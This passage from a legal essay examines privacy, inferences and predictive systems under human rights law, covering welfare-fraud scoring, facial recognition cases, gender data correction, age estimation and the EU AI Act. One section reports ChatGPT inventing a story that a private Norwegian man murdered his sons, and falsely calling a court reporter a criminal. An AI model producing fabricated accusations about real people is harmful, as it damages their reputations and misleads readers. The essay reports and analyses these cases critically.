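Rumbold and Wilson imagine an actress called Annabel, who posts her DNA online to encourage others to donate theirs to research. A geneticist works out from it that she has a rare disorder and tells the newspapers. On Thomson's view Annabel has no complaint, which seems wrong. But Rumbold and Wilson also accept the stranger consequence that if Sherlock Holmes met Annabel at a party and set out to deduce her illness from her stories, he would infringe her right to privacy even if he told nobody.

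Several qualifications make this duty easier to accept. It does not apply when people cannot help drawing a conclusion, and it covers only what they have reason to think the other person wants to keep private. An infringement can also be justified, for example when a detective investigates a suspect. Lawyers similarly distinguish an interference, which may be justified, from a violation, which is not.

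Mainz replies that people can waive a right unintentionally if consent depends on what they communicate rather than on what they have in mind. He adds that on the rival view, a man who knows how truck owners vote might have to put his fingers in his ears when a neighbour starts talking about his own truck. This is a good objection to policing what people think. It has little force when applied to a public agency, which infers a claimant's health only if somebody decides to build and run a model.

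The philosopher Lauritz Munch defends the view that inferences can violate privacy by comparing them to an X-ray. Using an X-ray device to see inside somebody's locked safe violates their privacy. If a predictive system could establish the contents with evidence of about the same strength, Munch sees no necessary moral difference between the two. Mainz answers that the predictor, unlike the person with the X-ray device, may have started from legitimately obtained information. But this does not explain why the owner should mind one more than the other, since both reveal the same secret. The comparison gives the claimant less support, because a score of 0.64 is much weaker evidence than an X-ray image.

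### A friend's guess and an unread score

Rumbold and Wilson give the example of a man who says he spent the summer training as a chef, and whose guest realises from one mouthful of his coq au vin that he did not. On Mainz's view, the guest has done nothing wrong because he obtained the evidence honestly. Rumbold and Wilson reason that he could not help noticing, and would object only if he investigated further or told other people. Article 17 would probably not cover the inference at all, because an unspoken thought is even less like a record than the photographs of demonstrators in a case that the European Court of Human Rights recalled in *S. and Marper*. There was no interference in that case because the authorities had neither entered the photographs in a data-processing system nor tried to identify anyone.

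The law gives a firmer answer when the agency stores a score that no official ever opens. On Thomson's view this is unobjectionable, since nobody has learned anything. Rumbold and Wilson would probably object, because the agency set out to derive something the claimant was keeping to herself. The European Court's rulings support the same result, because they treat storage as an interference even if nobody uses the data, and *Drelon* applied this to a presumption. The UN Human Rights Committee would probably agree, since it has adopted part of the reasoning in *S. and Marper*.

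It is less clear how either body would decide if the agency computed the score and deleted it within a second. The Dutch girl's DNA case shows that deletion does not undo an interference, but in that case the police had taken cells from her body. The European Court's remark about communications that the services immediately discard suggests that it would find a slight interference.

### A false inference and an inference about a group

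The philosophers have less to say about mistakes. Mainz finds it strange that a false belief about someone could violate their privacy, and assumes that the reasoning in his examples is correct. Rumbold and Wilson are concerned with facts that a person wants to keep private. A falsehood is not such a fact, although it can still damage the person's control over how others see them. The law has gone further on this point. In *Drelon* the Court did not need to decide whether the donor had in fact had sex with men, because the service had no factual basis for saying so. No ruling described here deals with a score that has a sound statistical basis but is wrong about the particular claimant.

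An organisation may use data about some people to infer something about another identifiable person, as when Facebook infers the politics of someone without an account from what their friends have posted. Mainz does not regard this as a violation, because people constantly draw such conclusions about their friends' friends. Munch and Mainz note in *The Moral Significance of Privacy Dependencies* that some writers would expand the right to privacy to cover such cases. The EU Court of Justice has already gone some way towards this in *O.T.*, where it protected partners who had declared nothing themselves.

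The other form is a statement about the group alone, such as the 64% figure from the agency's questionnaire. It doesn't describe an identifiable person, so under the existing cases it probably doesn't interfere with anyone's privacy until the agency applies it to someone. The claimant can then complain about her own score, but not about the model.

### What a ruling under Article 17 would have to decide

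The UN Human Rights Committee could settle whether generating an inference is itself an interference if someone complained that a public authority had scored them using data it lawfully held. The state would also have to argue that the score added nothing to the original collection. If the Committee held that the score was a separate interference, a general power to keep records would not authorise it. Under General Comment 16, the state would need a law specifying what officials may infer and when. If the Committee held that the score only made the existing interference more serious, the complainant could still argue that it was disproportionate, but not that it lacked a legal basis.

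The claimant's case might not produce such a ruling. The Committee could find a violation because an official used the score to postpone her course, and leave open whether computing the score was itself an interference. It would have to decide that question in a case where nobody had used the score, but the complainant in that case, like the Latvian father, would struggle to show harm.

A complaint could also challenge a well-founded score that turned out to be wrong, if the complainant had a doctor's letter proving the error. The Committee would then have to decide whether a state can defend a false statement about one person by showing that it is usually true of similar people. The Committee could address models of groups in a general comment, by reading Article 17's duty to protect people by law as a duty to regulate the building of models that predict sensitive traits.

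## Who decides how a person is described in data

Even if the housing claimant wins a ruling that her depression score was an interference, she may care more about getting the score changed. For that she needs some right over how others describe her. Article 17's protection of honour and reputation and the right to correction in General Comment 16 give her part of that right, but they work best against descriptions that are plainly false. They are harder to use when she and the authority disagree about what is true, or when the authority's form has no answer that fits.

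### Forms with two genders

OHCHR pointed out in 2021 that a data set that records gender as binary misgenders people who do not identify as male or female. Software that guesses gender from a photograph usually has the same two options, and it may also choose the wrong one. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial classifiers on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from African and European countries. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but were no more than 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

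A year later, Morgan Klaus Scheuerman, Jacob Paul and Jed Brubaker tested four commercial services on 2,450 Instagram photographs, using the gender hashtag on each as the correct answer. The services were right for about 98% of the photographs tagged as women or men, 87% of those tagged as trans women and 70% of those tagged as trans men. They were wrong about every person tagged as agender, genderqueer or non-binary, because they had no category for them. Newer software probably makes fewer mistakes about darker-skinned women, but better accuracy doesn't help a non-binary person if the only possible answers are "male" and "female".

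In the leading European case on correcting such data, Hungary gave refugee status in 2014 to an Iranian, called VP in the court papers, on the basis of their transgender identity. The asylum authority nevertheless registered VP as female, although VP had produced medical certificates stating that they were born female and had a male gender identity. When VP asked for a correction in 2022, the authority refused because VP had not proved that they had undergone surgery.

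According to the CJEU's *GDPR and transgender identity* (2025), a press release on the judgment in *Deldits*, an authority must correct inaccurate gender data, and accuracy depends on why the authority collected the data. If the register exists to identify people, the entry would appear to refer to the gender a person lives in, not the one assigned at birth. The authority may ask for relevant and sufficient evidence, such as a medical certificate, but may not ask for proof of surgery. According to the passages in FRA's *CJEU Case C-247/23 / Judgment* (2025), states may restrict the right to correction only through legislation, whereas Hungary had relied on an administrative practice.

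Hungary's supreme court, the Kúria, has since avoided applying the ruling. A transgender woman asked for her entry in the national personal data and address register to be changed from "male" to "female". Szabó (2026) reports in *Clash between gender data vs Hungarian personal data register* that the Kúria refused, reasoning that the entry was accurate because the register copies it from the birth register, which by law records sex at birth. Szabó advised the claimant's lawyer and wrote before the courts had published their decisions. He argues that the register should show how she lives now because officials use it to identify people in everyday dealings, and that the birth register could still record her sex at birth.

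Szabó's reading is closer to *Deldits*, where accuracy depends on the purpose of the register. The Kúria's approach would also affect much more than gender records. If an authority can make an entry accurate by defining what the field records, the housing agency could label a column "model output" instead of "health", and 0.64 would be correct by definition. Considering the purpose prevents this, because an official who uses the column to decide whether the claimant can manage a training course treats it as a statement about her health.

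The Court of Justice went further for people who move between EU countries. In *Shipova*, a Bulgarian woman living in Italy wanted Bulgaria to amend her gender data, but its courts interpreted "sex" as strictly biological. The CJEU's *Member State legislation which does not permit the amendment of the gender* (2026) explains that such a ban hinders free movement, because someone whose papers do not match how she lives may have to dispel doubts about her identity at every check. The Court therefore held that a state must allow the amendment for its nationals who have used their right to live elsewhere in the EU. Someone who has never left Hungary would have to rely on *Deldits*.

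An organisation can sometimes avoid the dispute by not asking for the information. The French railway company SNCF Connect required online customers to choose "Monsieur" or "Madame" when buying a ticket. The association Mousse complained to the French data protection authority, which saw nothing unlawful. In January 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that a company does not need a customer's title to carry out a transport contract, since it can address people in neutral terms. The CJEU's *GDPR and rail transport* (2025) also mentions the risk of gender identity discrimination as a reason why customers' rights may prevail over the company's interests.

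France's highest administrative court then ruled that the title must be optional. According to the Conseil d'État's *SNCF Connect must make the collection of titles optional and not mandatory*, leaving titles off tickets would not make passengers harder to identify, and customers who like being addressed as "Madame" can still say so. The company may need the information to assign sleeping compartments for women travelling alone, but that does not justify requiring it from everyone. The housing claimant's best argument against the depression score is probably the same. If the agency doesn't need the score, it should delete it, and nobody has to decide what the correct score would be.

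### A wrong input, a wrong inference and a disputed judgement

If the agency does have a reason to keep its scores, how the claimant can correct a score depends on what is wrong with it.

The simplest mistake is an error in the records. For example, an agency might mark a woman as absent from an appointment when she was in the waiting room and nobody called her name. Without the recorded absence, her fraud score would be too low for an investigation. The right to correction was designed for this kind of mistake, but she also needs the agency to run the model again. The GDPR requires an organisation that corrects data to notify those it has passed the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. It does not expressly require the organisation to recalculate scores that used the old data.

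Suppose that every record is right but the claimant is not depressed. The score of 0.64 may still be correct for people with records like hers, and showing that it is wrong would require checking a larger group. If doctors examined 100 claimants with that score, they should find about 64 who were depressed. Chance would rarely shift that number by more than ten, so finding only 40 would suggest that the score is too high. A regulator could organise such a check, but an individual claimant could not.

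*Deldits* gives her a better argument by strengthening the one she could already draw from *Drelon*, the French blood donor's case. She can argue that a score officials use to make decisions about her has to be accurate about her, and a doctor's letter matters in judging that accuracy. Both cases concerned an entry in a file, however, so a court would have to extend them to cover a probability.

The agency would then have to decide what to put in place of the score. One option is to treat the letter as further evidence. Suppose doctors miss 20% of people who are depressed and wrongly diagnose 10% of people who are not. Of 100 claimants with her record, 64 are depressed and doctors would clear 12.8 of them on average. They would also clear 32.4 of the other 36. The chance that someone they cleared is depressed is therefore

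12.8 / (12.8 + 32.4) = 0.28

A statistician would lower her score to 0.28, but a doctor would write that she is well. Once a doctor has examined her, she would have good reason to object if an official still relied on the habits of other claimants. Replacing the score with the diagnosis would be more respectful and easier to explain. The GDPR also lets people add a supplementary statement to incomplete data, so she could have the doctor's letter attached to her file, although the rule does not require an official to read it.

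If an official writes that the claimant "would not cope with the course", there may be no record or medical test that could disprove this judgement. The Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem in 2017, in the case of Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland who wanted to see his examination script. The judges held that the examiner's comments were Nowak's personal data, but that the right to correction did not allow him to improve his answers afterwards. The comments could be inaccurate if, for example, somebody had mixed up the scripts. On this approach, the claimant can have the file corrected so that it records the official's opinion accurately, but only somebody with the authority to decide again can change the opinion.

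### An invented biography

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to kill the third, and was serving 21 years in prison. Nobody had ever accused him of a crime. The Austrian privacy organisation noyb (2025) pointed out in its complaint to the Norwegian data protection authority that the story also contained correct details, including his home town and the number of his sons. According to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, Holmen feared that people would think "there is no smoke without fire".

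The GDPR requires organisations to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data. noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune its model (train it further on selected examples) to give accurate answers about Holmen.

Deleting the conversation is easy, but removing the story from the model is not. A database would hold a row with Holmen's name that somebody could erase. A language model holds billions of numbers, which it uses to calculate how likely each possible next word is, given the words before it. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

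p(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Once a model's answer says that an unknown man came to public attention through a "tragic event", words about a death in the family become more likely, followed by words about a trial and sentencing. The model can produce this story even if it does not appear in the training data, and then there is no document to remove. The numbers in the model that made the story likely also contribute to accurate answers about real trials, so changing them may make those answers less accurate.

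OpenAI could block questions about Holmen or let ChatGPT look people up. When noyb complained in an earlier case about a wrong date of birth, OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could only block certain prompts, according to heise online. OpenAI has since added web searches to ChatGPT, which no longer repeats the story about Holmen, but he and noyb worry that the model may have retained it, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

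Researchers have also tried to edit facts out of models directly. In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* (2023), Vaidehi Patil, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal used such a method on GPT-J, a small model by today's standards, and could still recover the supposedly deleted information 38% of the time. Newer methods may work better. But even a perfect edit would protect only Holmen, and the next person with an unusual name would still have to discover the problem and complain. It would be more useful for the chatbot to decline to describe private individuals when it has no reliable source, and it seems reasonable to expect this of a company that knows its system invents things.

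No authority has ruled on any of this. noyb filed the complaint on 20 March 2025 and still listed it as pending in late November 2026. It argued that Norway could decide the complaint because OpenAI's Dublin office had no real power over the model, but the Irish data protection authority now leads the case. The Cross-Border Data Forum suggests that transfers to Ireland may also have stalled other European investigations into ChatGPT's launch.

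A claim about reputation would be harder for Holmen to win, because noyb claimed in its complaint only that the story could harm him if it spread. In May 2025 a court in the US state of Georgia rejected a defamation claim by Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely described to a journalist as accused of embezzlement. The journalist had not believed it, and the judge found that Walters had suffered no damage. A right to accurate data suits Holmen better than Article 17's protection of reputation because it applies even if nobody else sees the false data.

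### Synthetic faces and voices

A convincing fake video is often worse than a false sentence, because people tend to trust what they think they see. The protection of honour and reputation covers many such fakes, and General Comment 16 requires states to pass adequate laws to protect both and to give victims an effective remedy against those responsible. This protection works less well when a fake does not make its subject look bad, as when a cloned voice recommends a good brand of coffee. The Italian right not to be misrepresented would cover that case. European human rights law might too, since the Strasbourg court held in 2009 that a person's image is one of the chief attributes of their personality. However, that ruling concerned real photographs, which a clinic's photographer had taken of a newborn baby without the parents' consent.

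Lawmakers have mostly responded with specific rules. Tennessee extended its protection of name and likeness to voices in 2024. In May 2025 the United States made it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including images made with AI. The law gave platforms until 19 May 2026 to set up a procedure for removing such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Denmark's government proposed broader protection in 2025 that would let people demand the removal of realistic imitations of their appearance or voice, except for parody and satire.

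The EU's AI Act requires people who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. This may be enough for a fake political speech, where the harm comes from viewers believing it. Disclosure does little for a woman whose face somebody has put into a pornographic film. She has lost control over how she appears to others even if every viewer knows the film is fake, so the law should treat a description imposed on someone as harmful whether or not it deceives anyone.

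### Proving one's age

Correcting an estimate of someone's age can require them to disclose more personal information than the estimate did. A growing number of laws require websites to keep children away from certain content, and some sites do this with software that estimates a visitor's age from their face. The estimates are often wrong by several years, so sites set a "challenge age" above the legal limit, typically 25 for a limit of 18. Anyone estimated to be younger than the challenge age has to prove their age another way, such as with an identity document or a credit card.

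Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, tested six age-estimation algorithms for the US standards institute NIST on about eleven million photographs. The lowest average error on one set of visa photographs had fallen from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 years. Accuracy varied with sex, image quality, region of birth and age. NIST has continued the tests, and in May 2026 the best algorithm let through 1.7% of minors when set to pass only people it judged to be 25 or older, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*.

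Stricter thresholds shift the burden to adults. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining facial age estimation*, gives NIST's figures for one supplier:

| Challenge age | Minors who pass unchecked | Adults who must prove their age |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.9% | 8.2% |
| 31 | 0.3% | 19.9% |

At the higher threshold, nearly 2,000 of every 10,000 adults would have to prove their age, most of them because they look young.

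The chat platform Discord's plans for 2026 included estimating users' ages from their accounts, devices and activity. Users whom the system could not place, or judged not to be adults, would have to scan their face or upload an identity document to avoid a restricted teenage account, according to *Discord Voluntarily Pushes Mandatory Age Verification Despite Recent Data Breach*. In the 2025 breach, hackers attacked an outside company that handled customer support for Discord. SecurityWeek reported that they may have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents, which the company had used to review appeals about age, so the people exposed may have included users who had tried to correct a mistake about their age.

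NIST notes that software can estimate an age without storing the photograph. A human reviewer, however, has to see the document, and the support company had kept copies. A site that wants proportionate checks should count this risk among the harms of each wrong estimate, and delete the document as soon as the reviewer has read the date of birth.

The British Home Office plans to use facial age estimation at the border from 2027 to support officers' first decision on whether someone who claims to be a child is one. Asylum seekers often have no documents to correct the estimate. *Classified Before Heard* (Jha, 2026) explains that the officers' decision comes before a social worker is involved, and usually before a lawyer is. There is no right of appeal against it, only judicial review. A young person whom officers classify as an adult goes into adult accommodation and may face detention.

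In June 2026 Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom in the Netherlands, examined NIST's results for Cognitec, which supplies the software. The software classified more than two thirds of 16-year-olds as adults when it used photographs like those taken at a border, and more than a third when it used good office photographs. A leaked Home Office report on seven algorithms found that the best supplier's average error for girls from Sub-Saharan Africa was 4.6 years. People from that region were the largest group whose age officials questioned in 2025.

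The Home Office says that the software will assist officers, not overrule them, and that the Home Office will treat people as children when their age is uncertain. The department could also set the threshold well above 18. Lighthouse Reports found that the software would then mistake fewer children for adults, but the remaining mistakes would be more unequal. At a threshold of 18, a West African 16-year-old was more than twice as likely as an Eastern European one to be classified as an adult. At a threshold of 24, the West African was more than ten times as likely.

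Officers already make serious mistakes without software. Jha cites an official inspection that looked at 29 people whom the Home Office had treated as adults. Local authorities later decided their cases, and 22 turned out to be children. Because these cases had been reopened, the figure is not officers' overall error rate. Between July 2025 and March 2026, border officials found that 51% of the people they assessed were adults, while local authorities found that 28% of those they assessed were, according to EIN, a British immigration law service. The Home Office warns against comparing the two figures directly because the methods differ.

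Software might improve some decisions, but it could also make a mistaken one harder to challenge, because a young person would have to dispute both the officer's judgment and the software's estimate. For a child who cannot appeal, a second assessment by someone who has not seen the estimate is more important than a slightly better algorithm.

### Where self-description has to give way

A person's own account cannot always decide how their age is recorded, because some adults claim to be 17, and housing them with children puts the children at risk. The case for deferring to the person is much stronger for gender, because no one knows better how they identify and few other people depend on the entry. Even so, the Court of Justice accepts that an authority may ask for a medical certificate, whereas the Inter-American Court advised in 2017 that it should not.

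Authorities can often keep a record reliable without defining the person by everything in it. Suppose a doctor diagnosed the housing claimant with depression years ago and another doctor later found the diagnosis mistaken. If the clinic deleted the first diagnosis, nobody could tell why she had taken antidepressants. The clinic should keep it, with its date and the later correction, and show the current diagnosis first. Szabó's proposal for Hungary would similarly record sex at birth in one register and how the person lives now in another.

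Other people's freedom to speak is the more important limit. A murderer cannot demand that newspapers call him innocent, and remedies designed for people like Holmen could damage accurate reporting if courts applied them carelessly. According to heise online, ChatGPT also presented a court reporter as a criminal, apparently because it confused him with people in the cases he had covered. He is entitled to have the false accusation corrected, but if OpenAI blocked all questions about him, readers would also lose accurate information about his journalism.

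## When a state may use predictions about people

Correcting one entry does not stop the system that produced it, so someone who thinks a state should not be scoring people at all has to challenge the system itself. Since 2020, courts in the Netherlands, Britain, Germany and Strasbourg have decided several such challenges. They applied European or national law, but their tests are similar to the UN Human Rights Committee's, which requires a clear law, a legitimate aim and proportionality.

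### A secret model for welfare fraud

The Dutch system SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) did much the same job as the housing agency's fraud model. Municipalities, benefit offices and the tax authority could ask the minister of social affairs to link their files, and in practice they did so for the residents of particular neighbourhoods. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, tax, property and housing records. Software awarded points for each sign of possible fraud, and more points for rarer signs. If a person's total passed a cut-off, inspectorate analysts reviewed the case, and the minister could issue a "risk report" marking the person as worth investigating. The authorities did not have to tell the person, and they could keep the report on a register for up to two years.

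Campaign groups sued, and in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the Hague District Court held that the legislation violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and a pressing need, since the state estimated welfare fraud alone at between half a billion and a billion euros. The campaigners objected that SyRI projects had produced no results, but the court held that a state need not prove beforehand that such a measure works. It did not decide whether the law was clear enough.

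When the court weighed SyRI's aims against its intrusion on privacy, it ruled against the system, which it called "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". The government had kept the indicators and the model secret, arguing that people would otherwise change their behaviour to escape detection. As a result, neither the people SyRI scored nor the judges could check whether the indicators pointed to fraud, or whether they singled out immigrants and people with little money. The authorities had used SyRI only in areas they regarded as problem districts, which made the concern about singling out these groups more serious. No independent body checked beforehand whether each project needed so much data.

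The court did not order the government to publish the model, and it said that using risk profiles does not in itself breach the Convention. A government that published its indicators and submitted each project to independent review might well have met the court's standard. The housing agency could therefore gain more in court from publishing a mediocre formula than from improving a secret one, even if the improved formula would lead it to investigate fewer innocent people.

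### New facts from old police files

Laws in the German states of Hesse and Hamburg let the police link separate databases and analyse them together to prevent serious crime. The police in Hesse did so thousands of times a year, while the police in Hamburg had not yet started. In *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), the Federal Constitutional Court found both provisions unconstitutional.

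Under the judgment, automated analysis is a separate interference in German law because it can generate new information about people and even come close to a full profile of them. It affects everyone whose data the police analyse. The UN Human Rights Committee has left open whether such analysis is a separate interference.

The judges accepted that the laws had a legitimate aim, that analysis would help achieve it, and that no less intrusive means would work as well. The two state governments argued that police received growing amounts of increasingly varied data, which officers could not search by conventional methods, especially under time pressure. The laws failed only when the judges weighed the gain against the intrusion. The laws let police use almost any data, including data about people with no link to a crime, and any method, including self-learning systems, without requiring an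 "identifiable danger".

The court set stricter conditions for more intrusive analysis. If an analysis can reveal a great deal about people, the police may use it only to protect especially weighty interests such as life or liberty, and only when facts point to an identifiable danger. They may use a less intrusive analysis to prevent less serious crimes, but still only in response to such a danger. If the law restricts data and methods so tightly that officers learn only what they could have found more slowly by hand, respecting the purpose for which the data were collected may be enough. The court also judged the laws by what they allowed, even where the police did not yet have the technology. By that reasoning, a housing agency could not defend a broad statute by pointing out that its present formula is simple.

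Hamburg's provision became void at once, while Hesse could apply a restricted version of its provision until 30 September 2023 at the latest. On the day of the judgment, Bavaria's interior minister announced that he would create a legal basis for his state's analysis system in line with the ruling, according to Euro Security's *Herrmann* (2023).

### Faces on a watchlist

Facial recognition also predicts whether two pictures show the same person. In a trial by South Wales Police, cameras filmed passers-by and software converted each face into a set of measurements. The software compared these with a watchlist of 400 to 800 people and gave each pair a similarity score. If a score passed the threshold, an officer looked at both pictures and decided whether to act. The software immediately deleted the measurements of people who produced no match. Over about 50 deployments, it may have scanned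 500,000 faces. On one December day in a Cardiff shopping street, it produced ten possible matches, eight of them correct, and the police made two arrests.

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, won his appeal against South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition in *R (on the application of Edward Bridges) v The Chief Constable* (2020). The Court of Appeal found that the rules left too much to individual officers. The watchlist could include people "where intelligence is required", which could cover anyone who interested the police, and the rules didn't limit where officers could put the cameras.

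The judges added that the scanning would have been proportionate because its effect on Bridges was negligible. His lawyers wanted them to count the effect on everyone who had walked past. The judges replied that a very slight impact does not become weightier because others share it, though they accepted that a challenge to a general policy might call for a wider view. This reasoning would favor an agency that scores 50,000 claimants overnight, since each score on its own affects a claimant little. The German approach is more convincing for such systems because it treats an analysis as more intrusive when it draws on broad data and includes uninvolved people.

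The police also lost on equality grounds because they had taken no reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, according to the court's press summary, *The Queen (on the application of Edward Bridges) v The Chief Constable* (2020). The court had no clear evidence that the software was biased. A public authority therefore has to look for bias before anyone has proved it, at least under British equality law.

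London's Metropolitan Police adopted a more detailed policy in September 2024. It allows live facial recognition only at hotspots for crime or missing persons, in protective security operations, or where intelligence suggests a particular person will appear. In February 2024, the software had matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, to a watchlist picture of his brother. Officers asked Thompson for fingerprints and threatened to arrest him when he declined. He and Silkie Carlo, director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the new policy.

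Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo lost their challenge to the Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), because the High Court found the criteria for watchlists and locations clear enough. The court took arbitrariness to mean deciding by whim or malice, which it found the policy did not permit. The claimants had not argued that the policy was disproportionate, so the judges did not decide whether its benefits justify scanning the crowd. Page (2026) notes in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. Starkey (2026) reports in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* that the claimants planned to appeal.

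### A protester on the Moscow underground

On 23 August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist facing up to five years in prison over peaceful protests. Police found pictures of the journey on a public Telegram channel and identified Glukhin within two days, although the pictures did not include his name. A week after the protest, they arrested him at a station. He said officers told him that the facial recognition cameras had recognised him. A court fined him 20,000 roubles, about 283 euros, for failing to notify the authorities of his demonstration.

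In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the police had used facial recognition to identify Glukhin, although he could not prove it because Russian law did not require them to record its use. The Court reasoned that the government did not deny using it and offered no other explanation for such a quick identification. The ruling helps people who suspect that an official relied on a hidden score, because judges may infer that the score was used even if the state kept no record of it.

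The Court had "strong doubts" that the law was clear enough, since it allowed the processing of biometric data in connection with any court proceedings. It assumed that the aim was legitimate but found a violation because the processing was not necessary. Live facial recognition requires the highest level of justification, the data revealed Glukhin's political opinions, and his offence was minor and harmed nobody. The Court awarded him 9,800 euros. It expressly declined to decide whether police may use the technology in general.

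The five judgments turned on different steps of the test:

| Case | Clear law | Legitimate aim | Proportionality | Who won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SyRI, 2020 | Left open | Accepted | Failed | Campaigners |
| Bridges, 2020 | Failed | Undisputed | Passed | Bridges |
| Hesse and Hamburg, 2023 | Not decisive | Accepted | Failed | Complainants |
| Glukhin, 2023 | Strong doubts | Assumed | Failed | Glukhin |
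| Thompson and Carlo, 2026 | Passed | Unchallenged | Unchallenged | Police |

None of the authorities lost because its system performed badly. The Hague court did not require proof of effectiveness in advance, and the High Court refused to admit expert reports on the reach and effectiveness of the cameras because they were not relevant to whether the policy was lawful. OHCHR's stricter test requires evidence of effectiveness. If the UN Committee applied that test to a predictive score, the error rates researchers have measured could decide the case.

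### Evidence of chilling effects

The Strasbourg judges also said that using facial recognition against peaceful protesters "could have a chilling effect", meaning that people might stop protesting for fear of the consequences. They cited no measurements of this effect, but quoted a 2020 OHCHR report on assemblies, which says that many people feel discouraged from demonstrating when they fear being identified. The free speech organisation Article 19 had made a similar argument to the Court.

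In the London case, Carlo warned of the same chilling effect, but the judges excluded much of her evidence or gave it no weight because it was a campaigner's opinion. They did give weight to the police policy's requirement that officers consider chilling effects before each deployment. The law thus requires officials to consider the risk of a chilling effect, but not to establish how large the effect is.

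There is some evidence that surveillance deters people from lawful activity. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney studied how often people read Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American internet surveillance. Views dropped suddenly, and their long-term trend turned downwards. The study measured what people did, but it concerned private reading after worldwide publicity, and cameras at a demonstration may affect people differently. In a 2019 survey for the London Policing Ethics Panel, 38% of respondents aged 16 to 24 said they would stay away from events where police used live facial recognition. Some of them would probably attend anyway, since people often act differently from how they say they will in surveys.

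Neither study shows how many people a particular system deters, and no police force can count the protesters who stayed at home, so it would be unfair to make complainants prove that number. But a state should not lose a case merely because a chilling effect is conceivable. The argument that a system deters people is strongest when the system picks out political activity, as it did with Glukhin. Nobody has shown a comparable effect for benefit scores, although people who expect an investigation might decide not to claim benefits.

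### Ruling some uses out in advance

Deciding case by case is slow. The Hague court ruled six years after the Dutch SyRI legislation took effect, and Glukhin waited almost four years after his arrest for a judgment from the European Court of Human Rights. Case-by-case review also depends on someone finding out about the system and having the means to sue. A ban spares people from having to discover and challenge each system.

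OHCHR has moved some way towards bans. In a 2020 report, it noted doubts about whether facial recognition at peaceful protests could ever be necessary and proportionate, and said that authorities should use existing recordings only to identify suspects in serious crimes. In 2021 it recommended a ban on AI applications that cannot comply with human rights law. It also recommended a moratorium on remote biometric recognition in public places, at least until authorities could show that the technology had no serious problems with accuracy or discrimination.

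The UN human rights office's report of 18 June 2026 concentrates on human rights due diligence, a continuing duty to identify, prevent and remedy harm. The duty covers the whole life of an AI system, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*. CADE's *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems* lists policing, welfare and migration among the high-risk areas, so a housing agency would have to keep checking its models after buying them. This duty makes little sense unless a state must also stop using a system whose risks it cannot reduce. That requirement would work like a ban, but only after the agency itself admitted that its system was too dangerous.

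The European Union has written bans into law. Article 5 of its AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025, and several of its prohibitions concern predictions about people:

- Nobody may use AI to predict that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits.
- Authorities and companies may not use social scores that lead to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated context, or to treatment out of proportion to what the person did.
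- Employers and schools may not use AI to infer emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.
- Nobody may use biometric data to sort individuals by race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation, with a narrow exception for lawfully acquired data sets.
- Police may not use live remote facial recognition in public places, with three groups of exceptions.

The exceptions for the police cover specific threats to life or of terrorism, suspects in listed serious crimes, and searches for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction. A court or independent authority must normally approve each use. The ban on live recognition therefore largely moves the case-by-case decision to before the police switch on the cameras, which is still better than waiting for somebody to sue.

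The other prohibitions leave gaps. The rule on emotions does not cover police stops, a use that worried OHCHR, and the rule on crime prediction covers only predictions based "solely" on profiling or personality traits. The housing agency could argue that its fraud score rests on recorded facts and merely supports an investigator. The Act would cover the depression score only if a court regarded it as a social score on the ground that the agency uses housing records to decide on a training course. The agency would say that the two are related and that it postponed the course out of kindness.

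British campaigners disagree about whether to copy the Act. Liberty, which supported Bridges, wants a law inspired by it, with a short list of permitted purposes and independent authorisation for the most intrusive uses. Statewatch, in its *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework*, calls the Act's safeguards vague and easy to circumvent, and wants the government to halt the spread of facial recognition until auditors have examined police forces' data protection.

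### The case for regulated use

The British government wants the police to use facial recognition more, under clearer rules. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) reports that the Metropolitan Police recorded 962 arrests using facial recognition between September 2024 and September 2025, for offences including rape. The figure does not show how many of these people the police would have found without the technology.

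The Home Office claimed for years that the existing legal framework was comprehensive. According to Computer Weekly, it now calls the framework a "patchwork" and says it gives the police too little confidence to use the technology at a much larger scale. Clear rules are meant to protect the public, but the government also needs them to expand police use of the technology.

In November 2026, the Home Office announced safeguards and an independent watchdog in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The measures would form part of a Police Reform Bill. The government's biometrics commissioner supports the measures but wants lawmakers to define the safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026).

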